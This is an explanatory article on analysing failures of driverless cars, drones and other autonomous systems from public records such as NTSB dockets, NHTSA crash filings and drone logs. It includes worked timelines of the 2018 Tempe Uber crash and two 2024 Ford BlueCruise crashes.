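# Learning from failures of autonomous systems using public records, without simulation

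## What a post-mortem from public records is, and which records exist

A post-mortem is an analysis of a failure, made afterward from evidence that already exists. Engineers inside a company can use its private logs and source code and rerun the failed software, but academics, journalists, lawyers and safety advocates usually have to work from public records. These are records that anyone can obtain, whether an investigator, a regulator, a company or a third party published them. For example, a researcher doing a post-mortem might combine a crash report from a regulator's website with a bystander's online video to work out how fast a car was going when a pedestrian stepped out.

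Air accidents have long been studied this way. Driverless cars, drones and AI agents are newer subjects, and they are harder to study because the action that needs explaining often came from software that outsiders have never seen.

### Terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person commanding each one. In a robotaxi, for example, the passenger names a destination and the software steers and brakes. Other examples are a drone that flies itself to a series of points on a map and an AI agent that edits files on a computer to complete a task.

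US road rules divide automation in cars into two categories. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5 on the scale published by SAE, an engineering society) does all the driving within set conditions. Partial driving automation (Level 2) steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road.

A state record is a time-stamped record of a system's condition, such as its position, speed, mode or detected objects. The records used in *FlowATC* (2026), a study of flight-path prediction, are typical. They contain each aircraft's identifying code and callsign, the time, and the aircraft's longitude, latitude, barometric altitude, ground speed, direction of travel and rate of climb.

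A simulator is software that imitates a system or its surroundings so that someone can rerun a situation with changes, such as a pedestrian stepping out a second later. Re-execution means running the system's own software again on recorded or altered inputs. A company does this when it feeds a crashed car's stored sensor data to a newer version of the driving software to see whether the new version brakes sooner.

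Arithmetic on recorded values, however elaborate, counts as analysis without a simulator as long as neither the system's software nor an imitation of it runs again. *From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a delivery drone whose operator raises a control gain, a number that sets how strongly the drone corrects its errors. The change comes at step 4,850 of a control loop that runs ten times a second. The drone flies normally for another 80 steps, reaches a scheduled turn, becomes unstable and crashes. Dividing the 80 logged steps by ten steps a second shows that the drone flew for about 8 seconds on a bad setting before anything looked wrong. Loading the same autopilot program and flying the turn with the old gain would be re-execution.

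### Why outsiders work from records

These post-mortems do without simulation mainly because outsiders cannot re-run the proprietary software in a commercial driverless car unless its owner shares it. Drones are a partial exception, since the popular autopilot programs ArduPilot and PX4 are open source.

Another advantage of records is that they come from real events, with weather, worn parts and people behaving oddly. In *UAV-SEAD*, Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) gathered 1,396 logs from more than 52 hours of real drone flights because earlier collections relied mainly on faults injected into simulated data. Their set includes normal and abnormal flights and contains no artificial faults.

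A simulator can be wrong about the world. Regulators recognize this problem, and the international rules for automated driving that UN News (2026) reported in June require manufacturers to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. The problem would be worse for an outsider simulating another company's car, who would have to guess at the software as well as the street. These problems don't make records better than a good simulator running the real code, and a company that has both should keep both.

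### Onboard recorders and telematics

An event data recorder is a device in a vehicle that stores a few seconds of data around a crash. Carmakers install it, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sets the format. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), it is meant to help investigators understand a vehicle's speed, braking and throttle just before a serious impact. The basic rule dates from 2006 and requires only 5 seconds of data before the crash, sampled twice a second, but a requirement for longer recordings phases in from September 2028.

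The 2006 design predates driverless cars, and the speed and brake values it records do not show what an automated system detected or why it acted. In comments on the rule, a group from the engineering institute IEEE argued for another kind of recorder that distinguishes human from machine operation. The new international rules move toward this by requiring automated vehicles to carry their own data storage system.

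Telematics is data that a vehicle sends to its maker over a wireless link. It can arrive almost at once, but its content varies widely between manufacturers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* gives the example of a company that quickly learns an air bag has deployed but does not know whether anyone was hurt or the road was wet.

The recorder is in the wreck and the telematics data is on a company's servers, so outsiders see the values only after an investigator, a court or the company releases them. Much of the evidence in the other kinds of record comes from these two sources.

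### Investigation dockets

A docket is the public file of factual evidence that an accident investigation board releases. In the United States, that board is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which describes its dockets as factual reports and the evidence investigators consider when determining an accident's probable cause.

The National Transportation Safety Board's docket for a 2017 crash near Teterboro airport in New Jersey contained more than 900 pages of group reports, witness statements, interview summaries and a transcript of the cockpit voice recording, according to ISHN's *NTSB opens docket on Teterboro aviation accident investigation*. It contained no analysis, findings or probable cause. The board releases those separately and later, so anyone who reads a docket early has to analyze the evidence themselves. Some of the contents may also be partial, because the federal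 rule that FindLaw reproduces requires the board to file findings proposed by parties to the investigation, and a party may be the company whose product failed.

NTSB investigations go into far more depth than any other public source. After an automated test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB examined the limits of the driving system, the company's safety culture and supervision of its safety driver, and state and federal policy on testing. Few such investigations exist, however. As of April 2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed cases, Tempe and a 2017 shuttle crash in Las Vegas. Two more were open, both involving Waymo robotaxis. In one, a car passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin, Texas, and in the other, a car struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California.

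Some material never enters a docket. Federal law bars the board from releasing cockpit audio, so readers get a transcript instead. Access can also stop without warning. Skores (2026) reported in *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* that the docket on a UPS cargo plane that lost an engine on takeoff in November 2025 held thousands of pages and a video of the engine separating. It also held an image of the cockpit audio's sound spectrum, from which members of the public rebuilt the pilots' voices. In response, the board took every docket offline. Most came back within days, but 41 were still under review when Spokane Public Radio published *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026).

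### Filings with federal regulators

Crash reports are much more numerous but much less detailed. In the US, the Standing General Order of 2021, since amended, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. A company must report if an automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of a crash that killed someone, struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an air bag, sent anyone to hospital, led to a tow or caused property damage above a set threshold. For partial driving automation, the list leaves out tows and property damage.

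The public file lists the company, the vehicle's make and model, the month and year, the type of road, what the vehicle hit and a written narrative. It omits the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three more fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was built for, and the narrative. These fields are among the most important for a post-mortem. Companies also don't have to report miles driven or fleet size, so the file contains no measure of exposure (how much a system was used).

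*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) reproduces a crash narrative that shows how little detail a public record can contain. A car with its automated driving system engaged was traveling through a parking lot when it hit a chain hung across part of the lot. The narrative contains little else. The sensors may have missed the chain, or the software may have detected it and classed it as harmless, but the text doesn't show which. The company also wrote the narrative itself, and the agency publishes reports as companies submit them. Companies must file on time even if they haven't verified the information.

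Records of defect investigations and recalls give more detail about causes. NHTSA publishes short summaries when it opens and closes an investigation into a possible defect, and a manufacturer that recalls a product must file a report describing the defect and the remedy. For example, in October 2021 a test car of the robotaxi developer Pony.ai hit a center divider and a traffic sign in California. According to an account quoted in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a diagnostic function could misinterpret a tiny rounding discrepancy as a sign that the car had lost track of its position. The driving system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

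Only someone with access to the code could have found a rounding error, since video of the crash would not reveal it. A recall report is valuable because it gives outsiders a diagnosis made with access to the code, but they have no way to check it.

### Filings in California

States can require more than the federal government does, and California, where companies have reported more automated driving crashes than in any other state, has the richest filings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) posts each collision report as a separate PDF and had received 915 by January 9, 2026. The reports are awkward to use in bulk because each mixes form fields, checkboxes and free text, so Alam, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to extract data from 970 reports in *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*.

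For years the state also required companies testing such cars to file disengagement reports, which listed the times when the automated mode switched off or a test driver took over. New regulations ended these reports on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. That seems a fair criticism of the counts, but outsiders lose a long-running record of the reasons companies gave for takeovers.

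The replacements are narrower and better defined. Companies must now report:

- immobilizations, where a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away;
- hard braking during testing, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, where the car sheds at least 3 meters per second and decelerates at more than 5 meters per second squared for half a second or longer;
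- system failures that make a human driver take over;
- miles traveled.

A braking report must name the type of object that the system perceived and braked for. Almost no other routine filing records what a machine detected. The mileage reports give the number of miles driven, which the federal file lacks.

The old filings did not cover immobilizations. The California DMV had known of them only through social media and the news, even though Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set August 26, 2026, as the start of monthly reporting and September 30 as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. The memo governs what companies send to the department, and a filing becomes a public record only when the department releases it. Makers of privately owned cars may leave out the time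 and place of an immobilization.

### Tracks and video from third parties

Some evidence is collected independently of the company. Aircraft broadcast their position, altitude and speed by radio through ADS-B, and anyone with a receiver can record the signals. The OpenSky Network, which volunteers and research institutions supply with data, has more than 7,000 registered receivers (Sun, Olive and colleagues, 2025, *OpenSky Report 2025*). An update arrives every 0.5 to 2 seconds, in which time an airliner on approach at 140 knots covers roughly 36 to 144 meters. The updates are frequent enough to trace a flight path but not to capture a sudden control movement.

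A good antenna reaches 400 to 500 kilometers, but only along a line of sight. Coverage is therefore poor over oceans and thinly populated regions, and low-flying aircraft can drop below a receiver's horizon. *FlowATC* stored no values that show what a pilot or an autopilot commanded. The broadcast position comes mainly from the aircraft's own satellite navigation, so if that navigation is wrong, every receiver will store the same wrong position. OpenSky's precise arrival times allow a partial check, because an analyst can compare when several receivers received the same signal and calculate where it came from.

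For cars, the nearest equivalent is video from dashcams, street cameras and school buses. Many US school buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass while children are boarding. These cameras can show a driverless car's path along with the bus's lights and stop sign, and the car's operator doesn't control them. In *AVOID*, Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023) extracted a vehicle's path from crash footage to recover its braking and steering. Video shows what the car did and what was visible around it, but not what its software detected.

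### Shared drone logs

The most detailed public state records come from hobbyists, researchers and companies that fly drones on PX4 and upload the logs. PX4's *Statistical Flight Log Analysis* describes a library of these logs that anyone can browse or download in bulk. The library covers many vehicle types, flight modes and software versions, including versions still in development.

A PX4 log holds sensor outputs, GPS positions, commands and motor signals. For a drone with obstacle avoidance, *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) lists three further series: the points the autopilot would have flown to if there were no obstacles, the safer points the avoidance software substituted, and the drone's actual path. An analyst can compare the three to see whether a collision followed from a bad plan or from poor execution of a good one, but public crash reports on cars contain no comparable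 data.

Kim and colleagues point out, however, that ordinary drone logs record the vehicle's condition and events but not which parts of the code ran. In their delivery example, the underlying bug was that the program never checked whether the new gain was valid. The log shows the drone becoming unstable, but no one could find the missing check from it.

### The argument and its six premises

People who study these records hope to conclude that a change based on past failures will prevent later ones. The argument for that conclusion requires six premises.

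1. The recorded times and values are right.
2. Nothing essential is missing.
3. The record singles out one fault.
4. An analyst can work out from the record what would have prevented the failure.
5. The recorded failures represent those that occur.
6. The lesson still holds after the software changes.

Authors rarely state the assumptions they make about logs. Kim and colleagues do, and their assumptions include that nobody has corrupted the logs and that investigators can recover them in full after a crash. If either assumption is false, any analysis based on the logs may be wrong.

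The drone also shows why the third and fourth premises are separate. Even with a perfect log, a reader who sees the trouble appear at the turn might blame the turn, the extra load, the wind or the gain. If the reader correctly settles on the gain, there are still several possible remedies: the operator could have left the setting alone, the program could have rejected the change, or the route could have had a gentler corner. The claim that any of these would have prevented the trouble is a counterfactual, and the log covers only the flight that took place.

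The fifth premise matters when someone describes what usually goes wrong, but not when they explain a single crash. Of the crashes that Zheng and colleagues took from news reports, 43.8% involved a death or an incapacitating injury, which the researchers attribute to the press favoring severe accidents. NHTSA also warns against treating its own file as statistically representative of all crashes.

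Pony.ai's recall is a difficult case for the sixth. The company corrected the faulty code immediately after the crash, so the public account describes software that its three recalled cars no longer ran. We can learn nothing more about those cars from the rounding error itself. The broader lesson that a self-check should not shut down a moving car's driving system over a harmless discrepancy might apply to later versions and to other companies' cars, but the recall report alone is not enough to show that it does.

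## Putting events in order from recorded data

Most post-mortems start with a timeline, a list of events in order with their times. If the times are wrong, an effect can seem to come before its cause, and all of the analyst's later conclusions may be wrong too. Building a timeline is therefore also the first test of whether the recorded times and values are right.

### How to build a timeline

The analyst begins by finding the last moment when everything was normal and the first moment when something wasn't. These show which part of the record to read closely, but it is safer to start well before the first visible problem. The delivery drone that Kim and colleagues describe flew normally for 8 seconds after its operator entered a bad setting, so an analyst who started at the first wobble would have missed the setting change.

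The next step is to put the times from every source on a single timeline. A car's log might count milliseconds since its computer started, while phone records give the time of day and a video gives only frame numbers. The easiest way to line them up is to find an event that appears in all of them. In a crash this is usually the impact, which becomes time zero. The moment of impact still has to be defined, because one device may count from first contact and another from when the car's speed has changed by a set amount.

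Analysts can also check a clock against an event whose time they know from another source. In *Was the clock correct?*, Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) call such an event a time anchor. For example, if a dashcam video shows a traffic light turning red and the city logs its signal changes, analysts can use the log to check whether the dashcam's clock was right.

After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in January 2025, investigators had to synchronize the helicopter's flight data with cockpit recordings, controllers' radio traffic and radar data because it had no time stamps, according to AVweb's *NTSB Delayed In Altitude Verification Of Collision Aircraft*. The airliner's data was easier to align, and an investigator said in an NTSB briefing, transcribed in Rev's *D.C. Crash Update*, that the team had already matched its flight recorder to its ADS-B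 broadcasts.

Once the clocks are aligned, the analyst merges the sources into one list and marks each entry as measured or inferred. A speed reading is measured, but "the car braked for the cyclist" is inferred, even if the brakes came on just after the cyclist appeared.

The last step is to check that the listed events are physically possible. In the Washington collision, radar data put the helicopter at 200 feet, while the airliner's recorder showed 325 feet, give or take 25. Two aircraft that collide must be at nearly the same height, so at least one value was wrong or belonged to a different moment. Timing alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because an airliner on approach typically descends at about 700 feet a minute, or 12 feet a second. If only the airliner's height was changing, the clocks would have to differ by about 10 seconds.

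### How timing errors become distance errors

An error in time multiplied by speed gives the error in position. A car at 45 mph covers about 20 meters a second, so an error of a tenth of a second puts the car 2 meters from its true position. Timing errors commonly come from the sampling interval, clock offset and transmission delay.

The sampling interval is the time between one reading and the next. With an event data recorder that meets only the 2006 US rule, a car at 45 mph travels 10 meters between readings. The amended rule requires 20 seconds of data before the crash and ten readings a second, which cuts the distance to 2 meters. NHTSA has given most carmakers until September 2031 to meet it in all their new vehicles that have recorders. An event always happens before the reading that first shows it, so sampling errors make events seem later than they were. An event shorter than the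 interval, such as a quick tap on the brakes, may not show up.

Clock offset is a fixed difference between two clocks. If a dashcam's clock is 2 seconds fast, every event in its video gets a time 2 seconds too late. The order of events within the video and the time between them are still correct. But when the analyst merges the video with another source, a 2-second offset misplaces a car traveling at 45 mph by 40 meters. Offsets can be much larger. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how security software orders events on computers, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% had clocks within 10 seconds of a reference clock.

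Transmission delay, the time a message takes to arrive, causes errors when the receiver rather than the sender adds the time stamp. If a car's report of an air bag deployment takes half a second to reach the company's server, the server records the deployment half a second late. Heinzl and Nissl call the server's time "observation time" to distinguish it from the time of the event. Delays vary from message to message, so messages can arrive in the wrong order, and an analyst can't correct the time stamps by subtracting a constant.

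Because of these errors, two time stamps don't always show which event came first. Suppose that clock A is never wrong by more than δ<sub>A</sub> and clock B by more than δ<sub>B</sub>. The time stamps t<sub>A</sub> and t<sub>B</sub> prove the order only if

|t<sub>A</sub> − t<sub>B</sub>| > δ<sub>A</sub> + δ<sub>B</sub>

If a car's log is accurate to 0.1 seconds and a video to 0.3 seconds, an event in the log and an event in the video with recorded times less than 0.4 seconds apart could have happened in either order. *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (2025) describes a similar problem in parcel delivery, where a central system logs the order for each package but the courier logs the delivery by hand.

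When time stamps don't establish the order of events, it can sometimes be inferred from cause and effect. For example, a car can't react to an object before detecting it, so the detection came first even if the time stamps show otherwise.

### The Tempe crash

The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, is a good case for trying out the method because the public record includes what the car's software detected. The car, a modified Volvo SUV belonging to Uber's self-driving unit, was driving itself at night with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if needed. It hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

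NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, in the docket, has a table that lists events by time before impact. NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), repeats the table with more precise speeds. The version below uses those speeds and adds the car's distance from the point of impact. The distances are inferred from the speeds, and the other columns come from the car's log. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

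| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification and system response | Calculated distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects a vehicle, not in the car's path | 110 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, static | 102 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, static | 82 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, traveling in the left lane | 76 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | 74 to 52 |
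| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, static | 50 |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, traveling in the left lane | 48 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, static, partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around it | 28 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; suppression of braking begins | 22 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; suppression ends and an alert sounds | 4 |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the steering wheel | 0.3 |

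In the last normal entry, just before the table starts, the car reached 44 mph at 5.8 seconds before impact, having sped up from 35 mph because the speed limit had risen. The first abnormal entry is at 5.6 seconds, when the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. This error is obvious only in hindsight. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so searching the log for fault messages would have found nothing.

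The operator's part in the crash is another reason to start the timeline early. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, before the radar detected anything. Video shows that in about the last 3 minutes she had looked 23 times toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. A timeline that began at first detection would omit nearly all of this.

### Why each new classification discarded the object's history

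The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. When the classification changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as if it had just appeared. A single position doesn't show an object's direction or speed.

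The "unknown object" class added to the problem because the system assigned no goal to objects in it. The system treated these objects as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Each time the system reclassified the woman as an "unknown object", it predicted that she would stay where she was.

Keeping one classification for longer might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had kept the same classification since the previous entry, so it had some history to use. Both times it predicted that the object would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

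Her actual path was much simpler. She was about 10 feet from the curb of the median when she was first detected. The center of the car's lane was about 40 feet from that curb, based on the lane widths in NTSB's final report. So she covered roughly 30 feet (9 meters) in 5.6 seconds, a brisk walk at 1.6 meters a second. If her pace was steady, two positions a second apart would have shown her heading toward the car's lane.

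### The last second and a half

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer to the right of the object. The plan remained possible for the next two data points but was impossible by 1.2 seconds, which suggests that the log had a data point about every tenth of a second. At that point the system detected an emergency, which its designers defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 meters per second squared each second.

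When the system recognized an emergency, it held back its planned braking for 1 second, a pause Uber called action suppression. The pause gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber said it added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The car covered about 19 of its remaining 22 meters in that second.

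When the pause ended, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began steering 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was about 35 centimeters away, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The timeline alone is not enough to determine whether earlier braking could have prevented the crash.

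Several events in the table share a time. At 1.2 seconds, for instance, the system classified the object as a bicycle, found that its plan had failed, and began the pause. An analyst has to infer the order of these events from the description of how the software worked, and should mark it as inferred.

### Adding the video

Video from inside the car shows the operator's eyes returning to the road about 1 second before impact. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade publication, wrote that she saw the woman only half a second before impact. Both could be true, because the video shows where the operator was looking, but when she noticed the woman has to be inferred.

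The video also leaves some of the order uncertain. The pause in braking began when the system recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, and the operator looked up at about 1 second. If the video timing is accurate only to a quarter of a second, she could have looked up before or after the pause began. The alert sounded at 0.2 seconds, long enough after her glance that it almost certainly did not make her look up. It probably did not make her steer either, because she began steering only 0.18 seconds later, which is very little time for a person to hear a sound and turn a wheel.

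The woman first becomes visible in the forward-facing video about 2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 38 meters away. A timeline should record this moment as "first visible on video", because a driver might have been able to see her sooner. NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than the video suggests.

### Checking the sequence against physics

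To find how far away the car was at first detection, integrate its speed over the last 5.6 seconds. Since the table gives speeds only at certain moments, an analyst can assume that the speed changed evenly between them. The distance covered between two entries is then the average of their speeds multiplied by the time between them:

d = Σ ½(v<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>i+1</sub>)(t<sub>i+1</sub> − t<sub>i</sub>)

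From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, for example, the average speed was 44.7 mph, or 20 meters a second, so the car traveled 20 meters. Adding up all the intervals gives a distance of about 110 meters along the road to the point of impact. The woman was about 9 meters to the side, which adds less than half a meter to the straight-line distance.

Rounding and small errors in the data don't change the calculated distance much. The *Vehicle Automation Report* gives speeds only to the nearest mile per hour, and using those instead changes the distance by less than half a meter. If every speed were wrong by 1 mph in the same direction, the distance would change by 2.5 meters. An error of a tenth of a second in the detection time would change it by 2 meters.

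The radar detected her first, at 110 meters, and the lidar followed at 102. That order and those distances also fit the sensors' ranges, which were up to 180 meters for the radar and over 100 meters for the lidar.

According to a note in the NTSB's final report, the car was about 243 feet (74 meters) from the impact point at 3.9 seconds. The distance calculated from the speeds is 76 meters. The car covered 2 meters in a tenth of a second, so rounding of the times is enough to explain the difference.

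A test that Uber ran after the crash provides a further check. Uber fed the recorded sensor data to a later version of its software and told investigators that this version classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 meters, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. Those figures give an average speed of 19.6 meters a second, or about 44 mph, which agrees with the average speed in the log over the same period.

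This agreement makes a copying or unit-conversion mistake unlikely, but it is weak evidence that the log was right. Uber supplied both sets of numbers from the same drive, so if the log had the car's speed wrong, the distance and time in the new test could have been wrong in the same way. Heinzl and Nissl point out that even a forged series of times can be internally consistent.

Volvo's factory-fitted modules provide better evidence. They recorded between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the crash, and the NTSB found that their data on the car's motion matched Uber's. This match is good evidence for the speeds, and therefore the distances, but not for the classifications, which the Volvo modules did not record.

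### What the table leaves open

The table lists only changes in classification and predicted path. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds the classification changed "several times", but the table doesn't give the number of changes or their times. So a reader can't work out how long the system kept any history during that interval, or how often it started again.

Uber also prepared much of the evidence. It gave the NTSB a summary of the relevant data and, when investigators asked, a playback of the sensor and motion data. Investigators used these to build the timeline, working in a group that included Uber's chief of staff for the unit and an adviser from Volvo. The classifications rest on Uber's data alone, though there is no sign that Uber changed anything, and the record is unflattering to the company.

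Some details changed as the investigation went on. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph, and the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds. It also stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator, while the later reports describe an alert at 0.2 seconds. The *Preliminary Report* lists the classifications as unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, but the later table starts with vehicle. The text of the *Vehicle Automation Report* differs from that table and starts with "other", the class for unknown objects. This may be because the text describes the first lidar classification and the table starts with the radar. A timeline built from the early report would have been right about the general sequence but wrong about the alert.

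The table also doesn't show whether the car began its planned slowdown before the operator took over. NTSB attributes this to a slight communication delay that made the data unclear. The car was already slowing for a planned right turn, so its falling speed alone doesn't show that the new plan had started.

The recorded speeds don't settle whether the planned slowdown had begun. Between 0.2 and 0.02 seconds the car lost 1.5 mph, an average deceleration of about 3.7 meters per second squared. That is three times the average over the previous second, which might suggest that the slowdown had begun. But the system's limit allowed braking to increase by only about 0.9 meters per second squared in that time, so the planned slowdown alone couldn't have caused such a sharp drop. Rounding in the recorded times could explain part of it. If the earlier reading came at 0.25 seconds instead of 0.2, the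 average deceleration falls to about 2.9, which is still too high. Either these last readings are less exact than they look or something else was slowing the car.

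## Records that are missing, too short or withheld

Investigators could build the Tempe timeline because Uber had logged what its software detected and handed the log over. Few public records contain that much. The second premise, that nothing essential is missing, can fail in four ways:

- no device recorded the information;
- the failure itself destroyed the data or stopped a device from saving them;
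- the data survive, but nobody can read them without the maker's help;
- somebody has readable data and does not release them.

An outsider may find the same gap in the record in all four cases, but its cause determines which facts or crashes are missing, and so which way an analyst's conclusions are likely to be wrong.

### Two crashes and five sources of data

All four gaps appear in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two crashes eight days apart. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a partial driving automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

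In San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, 2024, a Ford traveling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane, and the Honda's driver died. In Philadelphia on March 3, another Ford was traveling at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit when it hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a stopped Toyota Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. Neither Ford braked or swerved before impact.

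Each Ford had three onboard modules that could save crash data and was part of two telematics programs, which the NTSB calls Telematic One and Telematic Two.

| Source | What it is built to keep | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module, which contains the event data recorder | Speed, pedals, steering, seat belt | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| Driver-monitoring module | Direction of the driver's gaze, one photograph | Last 5 seconds and 1 second after | Last 5 seconds and 1 second after |
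| BlueCruise module | Objects detected, warnings, braking requests, images of the road | Nothing | Last 2 seconds and 1 usable second after |
| Telematic One | Speed, location and automation mode, once a second | Stops 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematic Two | Changes in gaze and distraction alerts | Last entry 6 seconds before impact | Last entry 23 seconds before impact |

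### Information that no device recorded

Both cars had Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which finds the speed limit from road signs or a map and lets the driver set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above it. None of the five sources records whether the feature was on or what limit it had detected.

The car's recorded speed in Philadelphia, 72 mph, also doesn't show whether the feature was on. With the feature on, the driver could have cruised at up to 75 mph if the car was using the 55 mph limit from its map, or up to 65 mph if its camera had read a 45 mph sign. With the feature off, hands-free BlueCruise allowed up to 80 mph. The recorded speed therefore rules out only the case where the feature was on and had read the sign. The NTSB named Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as a contributing cause, but it based that criticism on the car's design, because nobody knows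 which setting the driver was using.

The Philadelphia module also recorded that the car requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds. It does not record whether the car carried out such requests, so the driver may not have heard one.

A recording can also be too short. Moments before the crash, a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars. Investigators wanted to know whether the Genesis had hidden those cars from the Ford's sensors until it swerved, which is a hard situation for a driver-assistance system. The BlueCruise module's 2 seconds of data begin with a moving vehicle 71 meters ahead and 4.65 meters to the right, with 7.3 seconds to collision. That gives a closing speed of 9.7 meters a second. The Ford was traveling at 31.8 meters a second, so the other vehicle was traveling at about 22 meters a second, or 49 mph. It appears in one more reading,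 slightly farther to the right, and then disappears from the data.

Those two readings cover a fifth of a second, and by then the Genesis was already about a lane's width to the side. The NTSB could not determine when it had left the lane, though a few more seconds of data might have shown this.

These gaps recur in every crash of the same model, so collecting more crashes doesn't fill them. They also draw attention toward whatever the maker chose to record, and a cause recorded in detail can seem larger than one that left no data. The Fords kept 5 seconds of data on the driver's gaze but at most 2 seconds on what the sensors detected, so an analyst can describe the driver's lapse in much more detail than the car's failure. The evidence against both drivers was still strong. One was looking mostly at the navigation screen, and the other had been drinking and was probably holding a phone.

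### Data lost in the crash

In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module should have saved the same kinds of data as in Philadelphia, but it saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had stopped it. The NTSB pointed out that police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterward, but it never established why the module saved nothing. The lights show that part of the car had power when the police arrived, but the module could still have lost power at the moment it should have saved the data.

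Investigators could reconstruct some of what was lost. The driver-monitoring module saves data only while BlueCruise is on, so its file is evidence that BlueCruise was on. The airbag module showed that automatic emergency braking was enabled and that the car never requested it.

Nobody can determine whether the sensors detected the Honda, or how confidently. They may have missed it, or detected it with too little confidence for emergency braking, which requires the highest of six confidence levels. The cruise control may also have registered the Honda and ignored it, because Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The NTSB concluded that the car did not detect a hazard. That is a reasonable reading of the absence of a braking request, but the request would be absent in any of these cases. Whether a collision warning sounded in San Antonio is also unknown,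 because only the BlueCruise module records those warnings.

The module survived the harder of these two impacts, which changed the Ford's speed by 39.8 mph in Philadelphia and 34.2 mph in San Antonio. Two crashes are far too few to show whether severity affects which records survive, but an analyst should not assume that a missing log means an especially violent crash. If violent crashes do destroy more records than mild ones, a collection of surviving logs will underrepresent the worst failures.

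Longer recordings can be harder to save. A recorder holds recent readings in temporary memory, which needs power, and copies them to permanent memory after a crash triggers the recorder. If the car's electrical system fails, a capacitor has to supply enough power to finish copying. When NHTSA extended the required recording time, carmakers said they would need larger capacitors, and a suppliers' association said the copying would take longer. Safety advocates responded that longer recordings needed only a little more memory and minor software changes.

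Telematics can also lose the end of a trip. Telematic One sends its data in batches when the wireless signal allows, which may be why the San Antonio data stop more than five minutes early.

A missing record is sometimes evidence itself. The Prius in Philadelphia had a recorder designed to detect impacts from behind, and it held data on three events, but none was this crash. The recorder works only when the ignition is on, so the Prius was most likely switched off when the Elantra hit it, though a fault in the recorder would also explain the missing data.

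### Data that only the maker can read

Police in San Antonio and Philadelphia downloaded data from the airbag modules without Ford's help. The data included speed, braking and steering, but not whether BlueCruise was on, so police had only the drivers' statements about that. The San Antonio driver told officers that BlueCruise was engaged, and the Philadelphia driver said the car was in "auto drive."

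Retrieving data from the other two modules required Ford's technicians and decryption. The driver-monitoring module also required a tool that is not sold commercially. The NTSB concluded that without Ford's support, neither it nor the police could even have determined whether the cars were in BlueCruise mode.

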